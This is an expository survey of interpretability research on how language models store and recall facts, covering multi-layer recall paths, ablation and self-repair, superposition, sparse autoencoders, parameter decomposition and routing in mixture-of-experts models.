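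Their use of "specialised" also allows for far more neurons than the earlier studies considered. The gap between a topic and other topics typically widened until about 20% of the neurons were switched off. In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, that would be about 59,000 neurons for one topic.

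## Recall as a process spread over several layers

Researchers who trace information through the network, from the subject's name to the answer, find that recall happens in several steps, in different layers and at different tokens. Searching for a fact's neurons, or for the best layer in which to edit it, treats recall as a single step.

### Recall in stages

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) gave the standard account in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 and GPT-J, each on about 1,200 prompts that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). Since only attention can move information between tokens, they stopped the last token from attending to certain other tokens over a few neighbouring layers and measured how far the probability of the answer fell. Blocking the subject's tokens in the middle and upper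 layers lowered the probability by up to 60%. Blocking the remaining tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35–45%, and the critical layers were earlier. The last token therefore takes in information about the relation before information about the subject.

By that time the subject's hidden state contains a lot of information about the subject. Geva and colleagues converted the state at the subject's last token into a ranking of words and counted how many of the top 50 occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. For Iron Man, the top words included "Marvel", "armor" and "Stark". The share rose from layer to layer until it was close to 50%. Blocking the output of ten consecutive early feed-forward layers at this token lowered the share in GPT-2 by about 88%, while blocking attention there lowered it by less than 30%. In this enrichment stage, early feed-forward layers add many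 attributes of the subject to the hidden state, whether or not they are relevant to the prompt.

Attention then extracts the requested attribute. For 68.2% of GPT-2's prompts, the output of at least one attention layer at the last token, read as a ranking of words, had the final answer at the top, compared with 31.3% for feed-forward layers. The answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention was selecting it and not just copying the most prominent word. For 30.2% of these extractions, Geva and colleagues also found an attention head whose parameters linked the subject to the answer. Some factual knowledge may therefore be in attention heads, which the search for knowledge neurons did not examine.

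Some contributions to the answer come from the relation rather than the subject. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) describes attention heads that attend to the relation and raise the scores of many attributes of the right type, almost regardless of the subject. For a question about someone's mother tongue, such a head would raise the scores of languages in general.

### An attempt to take the lookup apart

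If knowledge enters during enrichment, the next question is how the early feed-forward layers add it. In 2023, a team at Google DeepMind tried to work this out neuron by neuron in Pythia 2.8B, using 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of".

"Jordan" alone does not identify the player, so the model first has to combine the surname with the first name. For two-token names, the first two attention layers bring the first name to the surname's position. Five feed-forward layers then process the combination, after which a linear classifier can read the sport from the hidden state. The team could switch off nearly everything else in the early part of the network without much effect. At this level of detail, the lookup can be located in those five layers at the surname's position.

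Three simple explanations of how those five layers work failed. The neurons that wrote the sport relied on earlier neurons that had already combined the two names, which ruled out single neurons that respond to a full name and write the sport directly. A classifier's accuracy on new athletes rose steadily through the first few layers. It should have stayed at chance if those layers were turning each name into an arbitrary code, unlike the code for any other name, for later layers to match to a sport. The five layers also weren't doing the same job in parallel, because breaking the connections between them broke the lookup.

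The team gave up after six or seven months of full-time work. It suggested that there may be little structure to find. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict that George Brett plays baseball, so there is no general rule to learn, and any parameters that match each athlete to the right sport will do. The team recommended treating the early layers as a black box that turns a name into a vector with readable attributes. In the terms used earlier, an athlete's sport is localised in representation, but nobody has localised the computation behind it to anything smaller than whole layers. The failure doesn't prove that this is impossible, because the five layers have about 10,000 neurons each, and 1,500 facts of a single kind leave room for many explanations that the team did not test.

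### The path to one answer

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg, 2026) identifies, for individual facts, which layers have to process a name before the model can answer. Its example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

They first look for the layer after which the model no longer needs to process the name. They take the hidden states at the tokens of "Angela Merkel" after some layer and copy them unchanged into every later layer, which they call locking. The model processes the rest of the prompt as usual. If they lock too early, the model outputs something generic, such as "The". In the example, layer 9 is the earliest layer at which they can lock the states and the model still outputs "German".

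That gives an endpoint, but the model may not need every layer before it. To test this, Hochman and colleagues run a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and save the hidden states at his name. They then choose a subset of layers to test, such as 4 and 8. Layer 4 receives Merkel's starting vectors, as if it were the first layer, and layer 8 receives the output of layer 4. The layers before and between them get the values saved for Gates, so anything later tokens read from those layers points to "English". If the model still answers "German", the information about Merkel must have come through layers 4 and 8.

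Trying every subset would take too long, so the search is greedy and makes the longest jump that preserves the answer at each step. Jumping from the starting vectors to layer 5 makes the model output the wrong answer, "English", so the first jump goes to layer 4, the highest layer that works. The longest jump that works from there goes to layer 8. The search stops once locking the name at the latest layer gives the right answer. The resulting path is minimal, meaning that each layer on it should be needed, but a shorter path may exist.

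Hochman and colleagues did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models, LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) and Qwen3 8B (36 layers). Path lengths in the table count the starting vectors as one step. The second path is explained below.

| | LLaMA, first path | LLaMA, second path | Qwen, first path | Qwen, second path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average last layer | 4.61 | 13.93 | 7.97 | 18.06 |
| Average path length | 5.91 | 9.47 | 7.97 | 10.47 |
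| Average skip size, in layers | 0.7 | 6.46 | 2.0 | 10.4 |

No single layer was enough for a typical fact. This result agrees with the DeepMind team's experience and covers many more kinds of fact. The claim that recall is non-contiguous fits Qwen better than LLaMA. In Qwen, 78.6% of first paths skip at least one layer, but in LLaMA only 33.1% do. For about two thirds of LLaMA's facts, the minimal path includes every layer up to the endpoint.

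The hidden state at the end of a path also does not contain everything the model needs. When Hochman and colleagues gave the upper layers only that final state and filled all the lower layers with Gates's values, the answer was wrong for 44.5% of LLaMA's facts and 56.05% of Qwen's. In many cases, later tokens also need information about the name from a layer partway along the path. The staged picture, in which enrichment finishes before extraction begins, is therefore a simplification.

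### A second path

The search for the first path cannot go beyond the layer found by locking. When Hochman and colleagues removed this limit, they found a different path for 80.1% of the facts in LLaMA and 82.7% in Qwen. These second paths are longer, end much deeper in the network and make bigger jumps. For about a third of the facts, joining the beginning of the first path to the end of the second made another working path.

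Part of this depth comes from the method, because a search that always takes the longest jump will end in deep layers if nothing stops it. Hochman and colleagues also repeated the search with a gentler change, filling the skipped layers with the latest state of Merkel's own path instead of Gates's values. The first paths hardly changed, but the second ones now ended at layer 17.73 on average in LLaMA and 20.87 in Qwen. The first path therefore looks like a fairly stable property of the model, while the position of the second depends on the search method.

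Hochman and colleagues show that the deeper layers can do this computation, but they say it remains unclear whether the model ever uses them for it in a normal run. The second path might be a leftover from training that works only when an experimenter forces information through it.

They also offer an explanation for why the best layer to edit is often not the one that causal tracing identifies. If an attribute emerges from several necessary transformations, an edit can succeed by changing any of them, wherever the knowledge is located. This is plausible, but they did not test it with any edits. One test would be to edit the same fact in layers on and off its path and compare the success rates.

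### How backups distort ablation

Redundancy can make an important component look unnecessary in an ablation test.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found something similar in a 7-billion-parameter model from the Chinchilla family. They measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly adds to the score of the model's top answer and by how far that score falls when the layer is ablated and later layers recompute their outputs. For most prompts and layers, ablation lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. One would expect it to lower the score by at least that much, since it may also disrupt later layers.

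Two reactions explain the gap. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. Some late feed-forward layers, which normally lower the score of the leading answer, also lowered it less when that score was already reduced. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 points to the score of "German" and a late feed-forward layer subtracts 4. Without the attention layer, a second one adds 3 points more than usual and the feed-forward layer subtracts nothing. The score falls by only 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 points, so the ablated layer appears to have contributed 3 points instead of 10. In the middle layers of the Chinchilla model, where these reactions were strongest, they made up for about 70% of the loss.

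Compensation of this kind is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured it for single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define it as

self-repair = change in the answer's score − change in the head's direct contribution

If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's score and removing it lowers that score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. The measured amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the network overcompensated, and the correct word scored higher without the head than with it.

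Some of this involves no backup at all. Before a model converts its last hidden state into scores, it divides the state by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head that pointed in the same direction as the rest makes the state shorter, so the model divides by less and everything that remains counts for more. Say the correct word has a score of 15, the head contributes 0.5, and its removal enlarges the rest by 2%. The formula that Rushing and Nanda derive gives

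0.02 × 15 + 1.02 × (−0.5) = 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21

More than half of the loss has disappeared, although no other component's output has changed. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling might account for about 30% of self-repair.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that the opposing components are also present before any damage, based on measurements of the undamaged model in a task where it has to name the right person in a sentence. A component that pushes back less once the component it opposes is removed is not a spare copy of the knowledge, so self-repair should not automatically count as evidence that a fact is stored twice.

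Genuine backups exist. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) proposes finding them by removing the main circuit for a behaviour and then checking which previously unimportant components have become important.

### One fact, several question formats

Nearly all of the experiments so far test recall of a fact only by having the model finish a sentence. In *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) ask whether the model uses the same parameters to recall the fact when the prompt is an open question, a gap to fill, a multiple-choice question or a statement to verify. They call these formats tasks.

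The study first tested behaviour, following 230 facts through 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training. If all tasks drew on a common store, a model that had learned a fact in one task should also be able to recall it in any other task it could already handle. In 47.9% of the 1,031 testable cases, it could not. However, a model counted as able to handle a task if it answered reliably on only a quarter of the facts, so some of the failures may reflect a model that was still bad at multiple-choice questions rather than a fact stored in the wrong place.

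The second experiment looks for the parameters directly. For each combination of a fact and a task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a mask, a list that marks every neuron and attention head in the model as selected or not. Training adjusts the mask, leaves the model itself alone, and minimises

loss = necessity + sufficiency + specificity + 10 × sparsity

For the open question "What is the capital of France?", the necessity term penalises the mask if the model can still answer "Paris" with the selected components set to zero. For the sufficiency term, the researchers replace "France" with meaningless placeholders and copy in the values that the selected components had on the original question. The mask is penalised if the model does not then answer "Paris". The specificity term penalises the mask if either operation affects the model's recall of other capitals, or of the same fact about France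 in other tasks. The sparsity term penalises the mask for selecting more components.

On wordings not used in training, the masks largely did what they were trained for. For the official languages of countries in OLMo-2-7B, zeroing the selected components reduced accuracy on the targeted fact and task by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. Copying the components' values into the damaged question restored 69–102% of the lost accuracy. (The prompt still contains the relation and the format, so the components only have to supply what the country's name would have contributed.)

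In these runs the masks for one fact could not overlap, because each new mask had to avoid components used by earlier ones. Elhelo and colleagues therefore repeated the training without this rule. They measured overlap as the number of neurons two masks share, divided by the number in at least one of them. The average overlap between tasks was 0.05 for neurons, about the same as for two masks of 100 neurons that share 10 (10/190). For attention heads it was 0.006. Random selections from the same layers would give 0.004 for neurons, so the neuron masks overlap more than chance would predict, but still very little.

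Elhelo and colleagues conclude that the model encodes a fact separately for different tasks. They argue that if the tasks shared a common store, removing it would harm the fact in every task, and removing the components that read it for one task would harm every fact in that task, but their masks have neither effect.

But when Elhelo and colleagues dropped the rule against overlap, they kept the specificity term, which steers masks away from anything that several tasks share. If a model had both a common store and components that serve one fact in one task, this search would select those components and leave out the store. The sufficiency test cannot rule out a common store either, because the values it copies may already contain the results of earlier, shared processing. Elhelo and colleagues reply that a component that serves only one fact in one task already encodes that fact, whether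 its role is called storage or reading. They also accept that components outside the mask may contribute. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that some of the parameters a fact depends on are specific to a task, but much weaker evidence that nothing important is shared.

### Whether a path is a location

Recall can be spread over several layers and still be localised, because a path includes only a small share of the model's layers. Excluding the starting vectors, the average first path has about five of LLaMA's 32 layers (15%) and about seven of Qwen's 36 (19%). This rules out the claim that a fact is in one layer, but recall may still depend on a few layers at the subject's tokens.

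Such a claim is not specific enough. The first paths in LLaMA end at layer 4.61 on average, so the paths for thousands of facts must run through much the same early layers. Since nearly every fact needs these layers, we can learn from them where enrichment happens, but not where the fact about Merkel is. The masks do single out one fact, but they do so by selecting individual neurons and heads, and only for one way of asking.

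A small set of components that recalls a fact may also not be the only set that does. Elhelo and colleagues zeroed the masked components while the model either answered at once or first wrote out its reasoning. For questions about which country a landmark is in, Gemma-2-9B lost 20–72% of its accuracy when answering at once, depending on the task, but only 12–30% with reasoning. Zeroing the components of a different task did more damage to answers with reasoning. With the most damaging choice of other task, these lost 11–31% of their accuracy, while direct answers lost at most 8%. When the model reasons in writing, it apparently reaches the same fact partly through components that belong to other tasks. Deleting the fact would then require finding those components as well, even if the first mask passed every test of necessity, sufficiency and specificity.

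## Features that do not line up with neurons

Elhelo and colleagues searched for facts in whole neurons and attention heads, the components that a model's designers built into it. Training does not necessarily divide knowledge along the same lines, so a model can store a fact compactly even when no single neuron reveals it.

Suppose a layer has 10,000 neurons whose values vary independently from token to token, with a standard deviation of 1. Whenever the text concerns Paris, every value rises by 0.05. This rise is too small to spot in one neuron, because it is a twentieth of the usual variation. But if all the values are added up with a weight of 0.01 each, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5, while the random variation largely cancels out and leaves the sum with a standard deviation of 1. Text about Paris can therefore be identified from the sum almost without error, and later layers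 can use it because neurons respond to weighted sums. Ablating a single neuron would reduce the rise of 5 by only 0.0005.

The weights of such a sum define a direction, and a direction that represents one property of the input is called a feature. The information about Paris involves every neuron in the layer but only one direction, so calling it "localised" means little without saying whether the units are neurons or directions.

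### Three features in two dimensions

Networks have a reason to use directions that cut across neurons: it lets them store more features than they have neurons or dimensions. This is superposition. The smallest example has three features, A, B and C, in a space of two dimensions, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's readout is the ReLU of the dot product between the hidden state and the feature's direction. Any two of these directions have a dot product of −0.5.

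| Active features | Hidden state | Dot products with A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, and B at strength 0.4 | (0.8, 0.35) | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature can be read accurately, because ReLU removes the interference. Two active features weaken each other, and a strong one can hide a faint one completely. All three together cancel out. The arrangement works better the rarer the features are. If each occurs independently on 1% of tokens, two or more coincide on only about 0.03%, whereas a network that gave A and B a dimension each and dropped C would be wrong on 1%.

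If the two dimensions are two neurons (in current models, neurons can have negative values), the first neuron responds to all three features. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Superposition would explain why the students in Geva and colleagues' study often found several patterns in one neuron. The idea that a concept can be a pattern over many units is much older than the transformer. Barez and colleagues trace it to 1986 work by Hinton and others.

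Superposition also complicates ablation. Setting the first neuron to zero deletes A but also lowers B's readout from 1 to 0.75. Removing the hidden state's component along B's direction deletes B, but it also lowers A's readout from 1 to 0.75 when A is active alone. Subtracting B's direction scaled by its readout after ReLU avoids this, because that readout is zero whenever A is active alone.

If researchers could count any direction as a unit, though, they could localise every fact in one unit. For each fact, they could compute a difference of averages, as in the work on refusal, and call the resulting direction the fact's location. Finding a fact in a few units is therefore informative only if researchers fix the list of directions in advance and use the same list for all texts.

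### k-sparse probing

Researchers use k-sparse probing to find out how many neurons are needed to detect a property of a text. They rank the neurons by how much their average values differ between texts with and without the property, then train a linear classifier on only the top k. Repeating this with larger k shows where accuracy stops rising. In the invented Paris layer, k neurons give a signal of 0.05 × √k standard deviations. With 100 neurons the signal is only 0.5, which is nearly useless, and a reliable answer takes thousands.

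*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee et al., 2023) probed seven language models for over 100 properties. Some properties had a single specialised neuron, while others needed a combination of neurons, and the pattern varied by layer and model size. So there is no general answer to how many neurons a piece of knowledge takes up.

Even if a probe succeeds with k = 1, the neuron it uses may not be dedicated to the property. In the two-dimensional example, as long as only one feature is active at a time, the second neuron exceeds 0.5 exactly when B is present. A probe for B would score perfectly using that neuron alone, even though the neuron also carries C.

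### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that learns a list of directions, its dictionary, from a model's hidden states. It has two parts. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a long list z of feature values, most of them zero, and the decoder tries to rebuild x from them:

z = f(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Here f is a function such as ReLU, the b terms are learned constants, and each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature. Training minimises

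loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zⱼ

averaged over many hidden states. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt state. The second penalises large or numerous feature values, and λ sets its weight. Some newer designs fix the number of active features instead. TopK keeps the k largest values for each token, and BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so that some tokens can use more features than others.

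In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model from Google. A hidden state at that layer has 2,304 entries, and the dictionary has 73,728 features. An average of 80 to 320 features were active per token, depending on the setting.

A feature gets its label from the texts that activate it most, but this shows only correlation. To test whether feature j affects the output, an experimenter can ablate it by subtracting zⱼ times its direction from the hidden state, or steer by adding a multiple of that direction, and then let the model continue. In RAVEL, a stricter test, the experimenter encodes the hidden state at "Paris", replaces selected feature values with those from "Tokyo", and decodes the result. If the selected features carry the country and nothing else, the model should now place Paris in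 Japan but still say that its people speak French. The score averages the success rate on the attribute that should change and the success rate on those that should not.

### What learned features have shown

In Korznikov and colleagues' experiments, trained BatchTopK autoencoders scored about 0.72–0.74 on RAVEL in the settings with more active features. An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5, because it fails to change the target attribute but preserves all the others. The result shows that a city's country and its language are at least partly separable, but each may still depend on many features, since the set of transplanted features can be large.

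Probing measures compactness more directly, and the results show that a concept a person would name rarely matches a single feature. For properties such as a person's profession or the sentiment of a review, the best single feature gave an accuracy of about 0.70 at one typical setting, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Features have also helped researchers separate different senses of "localised", such as where information is represented and where it affects behaviour. Sharma and Le used SAEs to study demographic information and found that it was strongly represented in early layers, but that interventions on it affected the model's behaviour mostly in later layers. Other researchers apply autoencoders to single experts, to routers and to the characters a model can adopt.

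SAEs also miss some of the information in a model's hidden states. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) cites a test that replaced the hidden states of one layer of GPT-4 with a reconstruction from an autoencoder with 16 million features. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with 10% of the computing power. If no feature matches a fact, the fact may still be in the part of the hidden states that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

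### Comparing autoencoders with random ones

Good scores could also come from having a very large dictionary, even if its directions aren't the ones the model uses. Korznikov and colleagues first tested this on artificial data, where they knew the true directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a space of 100 dimensions and built each artificial hidden state from about 20 of them. Then they trained four kinds of SAE, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

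When all features were equally common, three of the four kinds of sparse autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance in the data but found almost none of the features. BatchTopK, for example, found about 3 of the 3,200, while TopK recovered 99.9%. When the frequencies varied widely, as they do in real models, all four explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most frequent. This is a problem for anyone looking for facts, because a feature for an obscure person would be among the rare ones.

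The true features of real hidden states are unknown, so Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with ones whose training they restricted. In one version, they fixed the decoder's directions at random values and trained only the rest. In another, they fixed the encoder's weights at random values instead; these weights largely determine when each feature is active. In a third, "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting values.

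The soft-frozen SAEs nearly matched the trained ones. With 160 active features, a soft-frozen SAE explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for its trained counterpart. A language model described each feature and then used the description to guess which texts would activate the feature. Its guesses were right 88% of the time for soft-frozen features and 90% for trained ones. On RAVEL, the soft-frozen version scored up to 0.78, slightly above the trained one.

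"Soft-frozen" directions are far from random. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can consist of 0.8 parts initial noise and 0.6 parts whatever training adds. Two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.6 with a useful direction reflects a large amount of learning.

The fully frozen versions are the fairer test, and they did clearly worse on several measures. They explained about 60% of the variance. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the features had a description that was right more than 70% of the time, while descriptions of trained features were right 90% of the time on average. On RAVEL, the frozen versions scored between 0.57 and 0.63. If 0.5 is the score for doing nothing, they gained about half as much as the trained SAEs, or less. But they did almost as well as the trained SAEs on probing. With 225 active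 features, a frozen decoder matched the trained accuracy of 0.70 and a frozen encoder reached 0.65. Among tens of thousands of features, some will fit almost any concept by chance, so finding "the sentiment feature" with a probe is very weak evidence that the model uses such a feature.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the usual tests, not of SAEs themselves. If an autoencoder clearly beat the random versions, there would be better evidence that it had found real features. TopK's success in the easier artificial setting also shows that the method can work.

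### Sparsity, new inputs and rival dictionaries

Three further objections have a common cause, which a small example can show. Suppose "Eiffel Tower" has the direction (1, 0), "Paris" has the direction (0, 1), and the two always occur together in the training texts, so the hidden state is (1, 1). A dictionary with both directions reconstructs this state with feature values of 1 and 1, which sum to 2. A dictionary with the single merged direction (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs it equally well with one value of 1.41. Because the loss penalizes the sum of the feature values, it is lower for the merged feature.

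The first objection is that the result depends on the chosen sparsity. An SAE limited to one feature per token has to merge these two, however the model uses them. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that SAEs mix correlated features when too few features are active, and can reach degenerate solutions when too many are. The right number was known to be 20 in the artificial data but is unknown for Gemma, where the settings that Korznikov and colleagues tried differ by a factor of four.

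The merged feature also fails on new inputs. If a text mentions Paris without the tower, the hidden state is (0, 1), and the closest the merged direction can get is (0.5, 0.5), which wrongly includes the tower at half strength. Similarly, in experiments on artificial data with known features, SAEs that work well on familiar combinations of features do badly on new combinations because they learned the wrong directions.

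Finally, different dictionaries can fit the same data. Training an SAE twice on the same data, from different random starting points, produces different features. Larger dictionaries also tend to split one broad feature into many narrow ones. Bushnaq and colleagues measured this in transcoders, close relatives of SAEs that predict a layer's output from its input, and found that the number of features in use grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. A fact that appears to depend on one feature in a small dictionary may therefore appear to depend on several in a larger one.

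Mathematical work on the problem shows that a unique answer exists under additional assumptions about how the features combine, but it does not show that the features from any particular SAE trained on a real model are that answer. Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* that SAEs are good for suggesting what to look for. A suggestion does not have to be unique, as long as someone then tests it causally in the original model.

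### From activations to weights

Features describe activations, so they do not identify the parameters that hold a fact between runs. Parameter decomposition tries to split the parameters themselves into mechanisms. Recent versions write each weight matrix as a sum of very simple matrices:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term, called a subcomponent, takes the dot product of its input with v_c and multiplies u_c by the result. With v = (1, 1) and u = (0, 2), the input (1, 1) produces (0, 4). The input (1, −1) produces (0, 0), so deleting the subcomponent would have no effect on that input. Unlike neurons, subcomponents can lie in any direction, and there may be more of them than the matrix has rows or columns.

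A matrix can be split in infinitely many ways, so these methods impose conditions. The parts must add up to the original parameters, each should be simple, and the model should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The earliest version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, estimated how much each part contributed to an output and kept only the top contributors. Each part was as large as the entire model. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) call that method impractical because it takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings.

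Their replacement uses the simple matrices above as subcomponents and trains a separate network to give each one an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. Training multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between its importance and 1, and requires the model's output to stay nearly the same. A subcomponent with importance 1 therefore stays fully on, while one with importance 0 can be anywhere from off to fully on, in any combination with the others. This is stricter than switching off all the unimportant ones at once. If one subcomponent raises the score of "Paris" by 3 and another lowers it by 3, removing both leaves the score unchanged, but removing only one changes it, so both count as important.

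Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied this to facts in GPT-2 small. They decomposed the model on just two sentences, one stating that Kobe Bryant plays basketball and the other that Tiger Woods plays golf, and found 96 active subcomponents. In the first feed-forward layer, two were active only for Bryant (on the tokens "obe" and "Bryant") and one only for "Woods". Suppressing these directions in the original weights greatly lowered the probability of the right sport and had little effect on unrelated examples. The model could still name Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

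Christensen and Smith suggest that they may have found where the network stores the fact. The subcomponent for "Woods" is in an early layer, which fits the finding that feed-forward layers add information about a name soon after the model reads it. But the subcomponent might only help the model recognise the man. If so, it would help the model retrieve many facts about him rather than store this one, and suppressing it should also damage the model's answers about his nationality or birthplace.

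### Decomposing a whole model

Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a full language model this way, in the 2026 study that also examined transcoders. The model had four layers and 67 million parameters. They added an adversary, a procedure that searches for the combination of supposedly unimportant subcomponents whose removal does the most damage, and trained the decomposition to withstand it. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents ended up in use, and processing a token required 205 of them on average.

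The decomposition avoids some of the problems of SAEs. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents by a factor of eight, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The decomposition can also identify mechanisms that span several attention heads. A pair of subcomponents in the second layer makes several heads attend to recent tokens, and removing the pair's contribution destroys this pattern in all of them. Ablating heads one at a time would have revealed only pieces of the mechanism.

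How small a mechanism looks still depends on how strictly it is tested. After the text "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with a probability of 0.547. A graph of only 14 subcomponents makes the right prediction when the others are set to their estimated importance, but it fails completely against the adversary. The model also predicts ">" when the text stops right after "u", and a graph built to survive the adversary for that prediction has 162 subcomponents. Two subcomponents clearly matter, though they are far from the whole mechanism. Removing them from the full model lowers the probability of ">" after "v" from 0.547 to 0.046.

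The decomposition also doesn't fully reproduce the original model. Running only the subcomponents with non-zero importance gives a model that predicts text about as well as the original did after 12% of its training. If the adversary gets 160 steps instead of 20, it finds combinations of "unimportant" subcomponents that ruin the output.

To test editing, Bushnaq and colleagues changed the write direction of one subcomponent so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples also worked and had fewer side effects. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, so most other behaviours would probably be harder to edit.

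### Larger models

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, report that Bushnaq and colleagues' method fails on larger models. They decomposed one matrix from each of GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-3-8B. They then gave a language model five texts, four of which activated the same component, and had it pick the odd one out. Guessing would score 0.20. Components from Bushnaq and colleagues' method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 and 0.22 on the two larger models.

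Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.68, 0.62 and 0.57. It ties each weight component to a feature of the hidden states, in the manner of an SAE, and trains the components to reproduce the output of their own matrix rather than the model's final answer. When they removed the components linked to one target feature in Qwen-3-8B, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as when they removed random components. The figure for the older method was 0.9. The target feature still accounted for only a small part of the total change.

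Cao and colleagues dropped the requirements that the components add up to the original matrix and that the unimportant ones be removable in any combination, because these requirements had mixed or negative effects on their measures. The resulting components score better and reproduce what a matrix does on typical inputs, but they are not guaranteed to be parts of the matrix. The largest model they decomposed in full is GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 components across 72 matrices. They decomposed only one attention matrix in Qwen-3-8B.

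## How the router chooses experts, and whether it follows subject matter

An MoE model is already divided into experts, and anyone who runs it can record which ones the router picks for each token. If the router sent medical text to some experts and legal text to others, its choices would show roughly where the model stores its knowledge of medicine and law. The teams that built the first open MoE models looked for this pattern and reached different conclusions.

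### The early reports

According to *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026), the 2024 reports on OLMoE and DeepSeek-V3 found that texts from different domains use markedly different experts. Mixtral's developers found little sign of this when they tested their model on the Pile, a large text collection sorted by source, such as GitHub for code and PubMed for medicine. Each expert received much the same mix of sources, and they concluded that routing follows syntax more closely than topic. The OpenMoE team reported that an expert's specialisation did not depend on context.

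Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that special circumstances explain both negative cases. Mixtral's experts probably began training as copies of a single dense layer, and OpenMoE may not have been trained enough. Neither explanation has direct experimental support. The developers also had a practical reason to look at routing: they wanted to make sure that their experts had not become copies of one another. Any difference between domains was enough for that purpose, so they did not need to show that a domain had experts of its own.

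Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, repeated the Mixtral test on gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI with 24 layers of 32 experts, four of them active per token. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 parts of the Pile through the model and computed, for each expert and source,

preference = source's share of the expert's tokens / source's share of all tokens

If GitHub supplies 5% of all tokens and 10% of an expert's tokens, the expert's preference for GitHub is 2. Most values were close to 1 in early, middle and late layers. Some experts had a strong preference for GitHub or scientific papers, but they were exceptions. A weak link between experts and sources is therefore not unique to Mixtral.

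### Similar hidden states get similar experts

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick start from the router's arithmetic. A router is a matrix P with one row per expert, and it scores the experts for a token by multiplying P by the token's hidden state h. It has no other information about the text, which leads to a simple bound for any two tokens a and b:

‖P hₐ − P h_b‖ ≤ ‖P‖ · ‖hₐ − h_b‖

The left side is the difference between the two tokens' scores. It is at most the distance between their hidden states multiplied by ‖P‖, the largest factor by which the router can stretch any vector. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick prove a tighter bound based on the distance along the main directions in which real hidden states vary, plus a remainder that is usually small.

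Suppose a router's rows for three experts are (2, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0). A token with the hidden state (1, 0) gets the scores 2, 1 and −1. A token at (1.1, 0) gets almost the same scores: 2.2, 1.1 and −1.1. But a token at (1, 5), much farther away, gets exactly the same scores as the first token, because the second entry in every row is 0. Similar hidden states therefore guarantee similar scores, but dissimilar ones can also get similar scores.

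Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found this pattern in the middle layers of five MoE models. Pairs of tokens with similar hidden states always had similar router scores, while pairs with very different hidden states had anything from similar to very different scores. The measurements therefore support only the "sufficient" part of their summary, which calls similar hidden states "necessary and sufficient" for similar expert use. Even similar scores don't guarantee the same experts, because only the top k run. If k is four, a tiny change in scores can swap the experts ranked fourth and fifth.

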